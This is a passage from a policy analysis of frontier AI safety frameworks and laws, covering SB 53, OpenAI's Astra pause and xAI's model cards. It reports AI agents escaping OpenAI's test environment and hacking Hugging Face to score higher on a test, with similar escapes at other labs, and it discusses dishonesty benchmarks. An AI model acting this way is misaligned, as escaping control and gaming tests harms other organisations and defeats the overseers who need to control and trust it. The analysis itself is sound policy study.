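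The finding about pause promises depends less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Their wording confirms the finding for Anthropic and, in a milder form, for OpenAI, which kept its rule but added an exception. In its main recommendations, the institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing but asks nothing similar of OpenAI or Meta, so the four companies probably did not all retreat equally far. METR found in December 2025 that all four had halting conditions. This is consistent with the index, because a framework can promise to halt and also allow exceptions, and Anthropic changed its policy only after METR's count.

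The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Companies were therefore writing more about safety even as they weakened their promises about when they would stop. This fits the earlier prediction that lightly enforced laws would lead companies to publish documents well before the laws delayed any releases.

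### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The strongest evidence against a general retreat is that OpenAI paused some development over safety concerns. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until safeguards were ready, as its framework required. Fortune (2026) later reported that the pause lasted two weeks and was OpenAI's first over safety concerns.

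Karnofsky had predicted in February that a policy like this would not lead any frontier company to pause or significantly slow its work unilaterally. Two weeks is perhaps too short to prove him wrong, but it does show that a company can follow a demanding part of its own framework when no law requires it and competitors are still working. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also warned that monitoring the models would take about 20% as much computing power as running them, according to TechSpot.

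The framework was probably not the only reason for the pause. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Some OpenAI researchers also signed a petition calling for slower development. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but the breach very likely had some influence.

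Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which no longer had a general promise to pause, insisted that same month that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. OpenAI had such a promise and paused, but the promise may not explain the difference. The two companies had different models and incidents to respond to, so Anthropic might have continued under its old policy too. OpenAI also planned to revise its framework, so the rule that led to this pause may not apply next time.

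### What the retreat cost in reputation

Anthropic lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at the online forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another called the change a broken promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. He had already accepted that Anthropic was responsible for making the commitment seem binding.

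The criticism later spread beyond specialists. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision on pausing, among other complaints. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The resignation is weak evidence of how much the new policy harmed Anthropic, because Coxon criticised both companies and left seven months after the change.

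There is little sign that Anthropic lost customers or investment because of the retreat. In August it was still preparing to sell shares to the public, as was OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about the dangers of AI, although another investor found the warnings credible. Investors who wanted less talk of danger would probably not punish a company for loosening its safety policy. The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised the change, but the index ranked Anthropic first and gave it the same overall grade as in the previous edition.

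A ranking can only penalise a company relative to its competitors. When all the leading companies weaken or withdraw their safety promises at about the same time, a customer who dislikes what Anthropic did has no obviously safer company to switch to, so reputation does little to prevent an industry-wide change.

### Would a rule for every developer help?

Anthropic's main defence is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It argues that it would then lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence others, which might make the world less safe. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument. They at first disliked the new policy but concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without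 adding the new reports.

A rule that bound every developer would remove much of this objection. In the earlier invented example, a week's delay cost $20 million, but only $5 million when a law made every rival wait too, because no customers left for a faster firm. Now suppose the law covers only two of three equal rivals. If the lost customers would have divided evenly among the three, and only the uncovered rival's share still leaves, the delay costs $10 million. If they all go to the uncovered rival, it still costs $20 million. A single capable developer outside the law could therefore preserve most of the pressure to race.

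The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each expressed support for a possible pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. None promised to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause. A law that applied only in California or Europe would not meet their condition.

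Karnofsky doubts that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather pause together than race but races because it cannot trust the others to pause. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, a voluntary agreement would probably fail even with good monitoring. This supports compulsion, but only where a government has power over those companies.

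Even if the rules covered every developer, the tests would still be unclear. A firm that stands to lose $5 million would still have a reason to decide that its model is below the threshold. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic proposes that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. This would address the problem better than legally requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. If nobody can yet build the required safeguards, a strict rule would force developers to stop for an unknown length of time. Some people would welcome that, but lawmakers worried about economic competition may not.

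Existing laws are much weaker than this. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law allows developers to change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework for the law as much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document in May and said that some of its internal practices go beyond the law's requirements. Companies can therefore withdraw their more ambitious promises and still comply.

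The retreat could also make stronger laws harder to pass. Karnofsky observes that it is much easier for regulators to require what developers already do than something no company has tried. By that reasoning, a practice that leading developers abandon is less likely to become law, even if they abandoned it because no law bound their competitors. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

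### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a release much faster than any company's own policy had. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

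On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department cited national security and used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them, Fable 5, had been public for only a few days. Both models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. After June, a developer that refused to join the voluntary framework had to consider that the government might block its model anyway.

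This pressure changed the companies' release decisions, which the voluntary commitments and disclosure laws had rarely done. But it is poor evidence that compulsory safety testing works. Both companies already tested their models, so the episode doesn't show how a mandate would affect developers that did not. The government also set no public standard that a developer could prepare for. As late as November, it was refusing to release information about the framework, so other companies had to guess how to avoid the same treatment.

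## California's SB 53 and its first year

California's rules are public, unlike the standard behind the federal government's interventions in June 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a tougher bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as a "negotiated-down version" of a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI lobbied against it.

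SB 53 binds the developers it covers whether or not they had already adopted the industry's standard. Its effect on the behaviour of a company that had not adopted the standard depends on whether the law covers that company and how little the company can do and still comply.

### Which developers the law covers

The strictest duties depend on a developer's training computation and revenue. AGORA's copy of the statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computation. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

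SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training as well as the original run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The law would apply even though neither stage exceeds the limit by itself.

Published accounts disagree about how many models the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI that listed only three models above the limit: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that the law would cover only those two companies, starting in January 2027. That date is a year too late, and the number of companies is almost certainly too low. Epoch relies on estimates, and Anthropic, which is not on its list, has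 published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. The law does cover current models, but outsiders can't give a complete list because it doesn't require developers to disclose how much computation they used.

The limit probably leaves out many developers that had not adopted safety-testing rules voluntarily. None of Epoch's three models is from Mistral or Zhipu, the best-known companies that signed the Seoul commitments and never published a framework. CSIS estimates that about fifteen more models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a range where the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply but California's do not. The legislature set the limit this high to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, but only the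 legislature can change them.

### What covered developers must do

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside testers, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

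The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The developer must review its framework every year and can amend it at any time. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statute sets no standard for what makes a justification adequate.

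Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if they explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years.

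Developers must also send the state reports that are exempt from California's public records law. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office will begin giving the legislature anonymised summaries in 2027, so the number of incidents reported so far is not public.

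SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employee reports may be the best way under the law to find out that a company skipped its tests, since outsiders usually see only what the company publishes. The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

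Accounts of the maximum fine differ too, probably because an earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators cut it to $1 million, and Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) gives the same figure for the enacted law. The limit applies to each violation, so a company with several violations could owe several million dollars. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, for example whether a report filed thirty days late is one violation or thirty.

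Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and they apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with revenue of $400 million, must still publish a basic transparency report, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to.

### A standard that each company writes for itself

SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds, but the law does not specify the thresholds or which tests to run. The developer must also describe its approach to outside assessment, though the law does not require any such assessment.

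The law is therefore strictest for the companies that promise the most. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run a six-week trial with novices before each release, and another promises only to "consider appropriate testing". If both release a model after a quick benchmark, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. The first could avoid this next time by adopting the second's wording and publishing a reason for the change. A developer writing its first framework has even less incentive to promise a difficult test.

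Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded companies on their Seoul promises, said SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The honesty requirement has some value because it bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a company with a thin framework cannot legally claim to do more than it does.

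There is also a reasonable case for letting companies design their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in policies that don't work. Developers also have much of the relevant expertise. On this view, the state's role is to make companies disclose the evidence and to check their claims.

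SB 53 is weak on verification. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, and the statute gives no official the power to inspect a developer's tests. Ziosi et al. conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

### New practices and old ones with new names

In November 2025, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Bloomberg Law that the companies SB 53 would apply to were "basically already doing these things".

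Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and described much of it as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets out tiers of model capability with corresponding safeguards. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

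OpenAI published its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. Until then, critics had measured the company's compliance against its Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53. The change could matter in court. If the duty to comply covers only the document a company publishes for SB 53, the company can put its more ambitious promises in another document, where the state may be unable to enforce them.

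The table separates the practices that leading developers already followed from those that the law added.

| Practice | Before SB 53 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Voluntary, but common among leading developers | Compulsory for large developers, which choose the content |
| Publishing a model card | Voluntary, and sometimes weeks late | Compulsory by the time of release |
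| Using outside testers | Voluntary | Still voluntary, but large developers must disclose how far they used them |
| Explaining changes to a framework | Voluntary, and often incomplete | Compulsory within 30 days of a material change |
| Telling the state about risks from internal use | Not among the Seoul promises | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Not among the Seoul promises | Compulsory, normally within 15 days |
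| Protecting staff who report dangers | Not among the Seoul promises | Compulsory for staff who work on these risks |

Ji's description fits the first row of the table well but the lower rows less well. Even the duty to publish model cards is stricter than what companies did before. If SB 53 had applied in the spring of 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro was over the computation limit, Google would have risked a fine by publishing the model card three weeks late. Google might have replied that the release was "experimental", since the statute exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model. OpenAI could not have excused the missing report on GPT-4.1 by saying that other models were more capable, because the law's threshold is based on computation rather than capability.

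The rule on amendments also addresses the incomplete explanations Zhu found when developers changed their commitments. Anthropic argued in December that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their practices as competition intensified. A company can still weaken its framework openly, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy two months later.

None of this shows how the law affects a developer that was slow to adopt a safety policy, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed policies before the Seoul summit. xAI is a better test because it missed the Seoul deadline and has also had to file documents under SB 53.

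### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

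The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. According to the group, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do once it reached High ability in cybersecurity, and OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

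OpenAI rejected the first step. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were only for models that also had long-range autonomy, as it had explained in the safety report released with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said of the framework that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

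The framework's text gives each side some support, so a court might accept either reading. OpenAI's good faith would not necessarily settle the matter, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI's document required. If courts interpret unclear wording in the developer's favour, vague frameworks will carry less legal risk, whereas the opposite approach will give companies a reason to write more precisely, though not to promise more.

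In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, although he has sued OpenAI over something else. Ten months after the release, no public ruling has settled what the framework meant. In the earlier formula, p was the chance that someone both finds a breach and pursues it. The Midas Project complained within days, so a suspected breach can come to light quickly when the framework and safety report are public. We still don't know how likely the state is to act on such a complaint.

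### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned what was happening only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

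The attack was a clear loss of control, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This is because the statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and as far as is known, the attack injured nobody. The same condition applies to the theft of a model's weights. Harm from a catastrophic risk would also count, but only if the risk was on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

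The remaining category, which comes closest to fitting the incident, covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, which is arguably a different kind of test. But the incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state evidently thought it did not, though one could argue that hundreds of agents attacking another company's systems did demonstrate this.

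The definition was broader in an earlier version of the bill. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns in part by limiting some types of incident to those that cause harm. This removed the duty to report many near misses, which could have warned the state before anyone was hurt. Wiener told Pho's publication, *Mission Local*, that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

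The models' release status also mattered, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell entirely outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. That may be slightly overstated, because a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight, and the developer must follow its framework. The attorney general might have a case if OpenAI chose to promise monitoring in its framework and then did not carry it out.

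OpenAI disclosed the attack although SB 53 did not require it to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. They might have done so anyway, but the publicity around OpenAI's disclosure probably made it harder for them to say nothing.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

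OpenAI said it wanted to raise the standard across the industry, but it had commercial reasons too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that tighter security had caused the company "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had just paused some of its work on Astra for the same reason. A company in this position has an interest in a law that imposes similar costs and delays on its rivals. The request could also reassure regulators and investors that OpenAI took the attack seriously.

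Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, objected that the change could protect OpenAI from competition. Newer companies would have to pay for more safety staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews, all of which slow development. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules, writing to Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they also benefited OpenAI.

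SB 53 already exempts most small companies, which weakens the objection. Its framework duties and fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations is not a typical start-up. The problem would become serious if the legislature lowered that computation threshold or applied the new monitoring duty to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, as it did with incident reports. Some cost to competitors is still unavoidable, because those that monitor less than OpenAI would have to spend more to match it.

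OpenAI's proposal would also be fairly easy for OpenAI to accept. The conduct it described closely matches the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI was already building the safeguards it called for. Like much of SB 53, the proposal would turn a leading developer's existing practice into a duty for others, but OpenAI had adopted this one only weeks earlier, after a public failure.

### The state sues under older laws

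California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August 2026. At the end of September, his office announced an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, Bonta said the state was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

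In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

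The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, even though SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. One likely reason is that the older laws allow the court order Bonta wants, which would make OpenAI change how it works, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

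The state can use these laws against a developer that has never published a framework, so staying below SB 53's thresholds does not fully protect laggards. But part of the case depends on Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control, and that part would be weaker against a company that had promised less. The nuisance claim may be a greater concern for laggards because it is based on the danger to the public and does not depend on what the company said.

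### Stricter rules in New York, Illinois and California

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, adds little to SB 53 for developers that had not adopted safety testing voluntarily. CSIS reports that the final version uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as SB 53, so a company that is too small for California's law will usually be exempt from New York's too. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but its legislators removed the protection for whistleblowers and a requirement for outside evaluation.

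Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluation in its law, SB 315, which places duties on evaluators as well as developers. This could change what a laggard does as well as what it publishes, because an outsider could see whether the company had run its tests. But if evaluators only confirm that a company followed its own framework, one with a thin framework could still pass easily.

A Michigan bill would cover some cheaper models by basing its thresholds on spending instead of the amount of computation. It would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous year. The bill was still far from passing when CSIS reviewed it in mid-2026.

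California could go much further. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a group of state officials and outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

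State-set standards would close the main gap in SB 53, because a laggard could no longer comply by writing an undemanding framework. Independent testing could also help companies that lack expertise, which fines cannot provide. For example, a developer with no biologists could pay an outside organisation that has them. California has already passed two laws that could help create a market for such services. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

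These are still recommendations, and they don't specify what the baseline would require. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Some stronger requirements proposed earlier did not become law. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included this requirement.

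CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and the politics have changed since then. Even so, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because detailed rules can't keep up with changes in AI. The Trump administration also opposes many state AI laws, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge them in court. The concern about small developers would be more serious under a standard for every AI company than under OpenAI's request, because the standard would cover firms that SB 53 deliberately left out.

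## xAI before and after safety rules applied to it

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, makes the Grok models. It signed the Seoul commitments, but by the deadline in February 2025 it had only a draft safety framework, and that summer it released its most advanced model without a model card. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 have both come to apply to it since then. xAI has published four versions of its framework and a series of model cards, so outsiders can compare what it wrote before each rule with what it wrote afterwards.

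SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, but its legal name has not changed.

### From a draft to the first model card

In its draft of February 2025, xAI wrote that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development". Readers could not have known then that this excluded Grok 4, which came out five months later. In a disclosure about its training data ten months after the draft, xAI (2025) stated that it began training both Grok 3 and Grok 4 in about September 2024.

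The draft included example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. For instance, a model might have to score below 15% on a virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. xAI planned to choose the real limits later and promised an updated framework within three months, but it had not published one by the end of May 2025.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that the company did not answer questions about whether a model card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. If so, xAI had failed to publish its tests, not failed to run them. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked whether xAI had done the tests properly. Without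 a model card, nobody outside the company could answer that.

At the end of July, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. On 20 August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a finished framework and its first model card.

xAI's new framework (2025) set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The framework dropped the draft's example limits on dangerous knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers five of the draft's six tests, and Grok 4 scored above the example limit on all five.

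| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 15% | 60% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% |

This does not prove that Grok 4 would have failed under the draft. xAI tested the model without its safeguards, and the draft did not make clear whether its limits applied to models with or without them. It is also reasonable for a model to have extensive knowledge of biology if it reliably refuses to help with weapons. xAI took that approach with Grok 4, adding filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons because the model had scored so highly. This is some evidence that the company acted on its test results, though the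 filters cost it much less than holding the model back would have.

The safeguards therefore had to work, but the evidence that they did was mixed. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its own tests, even when testers used jailbreaks. But it did not report a result for the restricted biology and chemistry questions, to which its limit applied. Microsoft, which sells access to the model, ran separate tests. According to Microsoft's *grok 4*, the model was less aligned than other models the company tested and sold in the same way, and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The two companies used different tests, so both sets of results could be accurate, but a customer who read only xAI's model card would have got a much better impression of the model.

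### Grok Code Fast 1 and the limit on dishonesty

Less than a week after publishing the framework, xAI reported a result that exceeded one of the framework's two limits. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK for a new coding model, compared with the limit of 50%.

MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks the model a question in a situation where lying would be useful, then separately finds out what the model believes. If its beliefs are consistent and its first answer contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie.

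xAI released the model anyway. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant. It also pointed out that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. Elsewhere in the card, however, xAI acknowledged that customers could use it as a general-purpose chat model. The card did not mention the 50% limit.

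The Information reported the apparent breach the week Newsom signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch and had found the discrepancy, accused xAI of violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". "Quietly" is a little harsh because xAI had published the score itself, but readers had to compare two documents to see the problem.

The accusation looks correct on the plain wording of the policy, which described the 50% limit as a criterion for deployment and made no exception for coding models. xAI's best defence is a passage near the end of the framework, where the company said that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. It did not use this argument in the model card. If the passage excuses any release that xAI considers worthwhile, the limit barely restricts the company.

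A similar problem arose in September with Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that can answer with or without reasoning. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning, just under the limit, and 63% without it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents the non-reasoning mode as a feature for customers who need the fastest answers, so those customers were using a mode that exceeded the limit.

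These breaches matter more for what they show about xAI's decisions than for any danger they created. xAI ran the test and published the result, but did not let it stop the release. xAI used the MASK score to measure the risk of loss of control, but the score is weak evidence of that risk. A model might lie only because its instructions push it to, and never act against its developer. It is also possible for a model with hidden aims to behave honestly throughout a test.

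### The framework before and after SB 53

xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated in the opening lines that the document complied with the law. It replaced the framework again on 30 June 2026. The table compares all four versions.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of a catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Same | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
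| Tests of dangerous knowledge | Six, with example limits | Four, with no limits | Same four, with no limits | No tests named |
| Restricted questions answered | No limit | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No number |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Under 50%, as an example | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No number |
| Condition for release | Scores within the limits, with possible exceptions | Both limits, with possible exceptions | Same | xAI judges the risks acceptable |
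| Telling the authorities about an imminent threat | xAI "would immediately notify" police | xAI "may notify" police | Same | Incident reports where the law requires them |

Most of the December text repeats the August version word for word, but the rest clearly shows SB 53's influence. xAI copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote, which lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50. It promised to review risks such as a model evading oversight before using the model widely inside the company, a topic SB 53 requires a framework to address. It also assigned the staff responsible for each risk to audit whether the company followed the framework. These changes added to xAI's written commitments, but none required a new test or a stricter limit.

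The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) is much more thorough and follows the EU's code. xAI adopted the code's four categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It promised a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, with smaller evaluations after events such as a serious incident or the release of an updated model. In the earlier versions, xAI aimed to protect its model weights from non-state thieves. It now promised to keep a documented security goal that also accounts for state-sponsored attackers.

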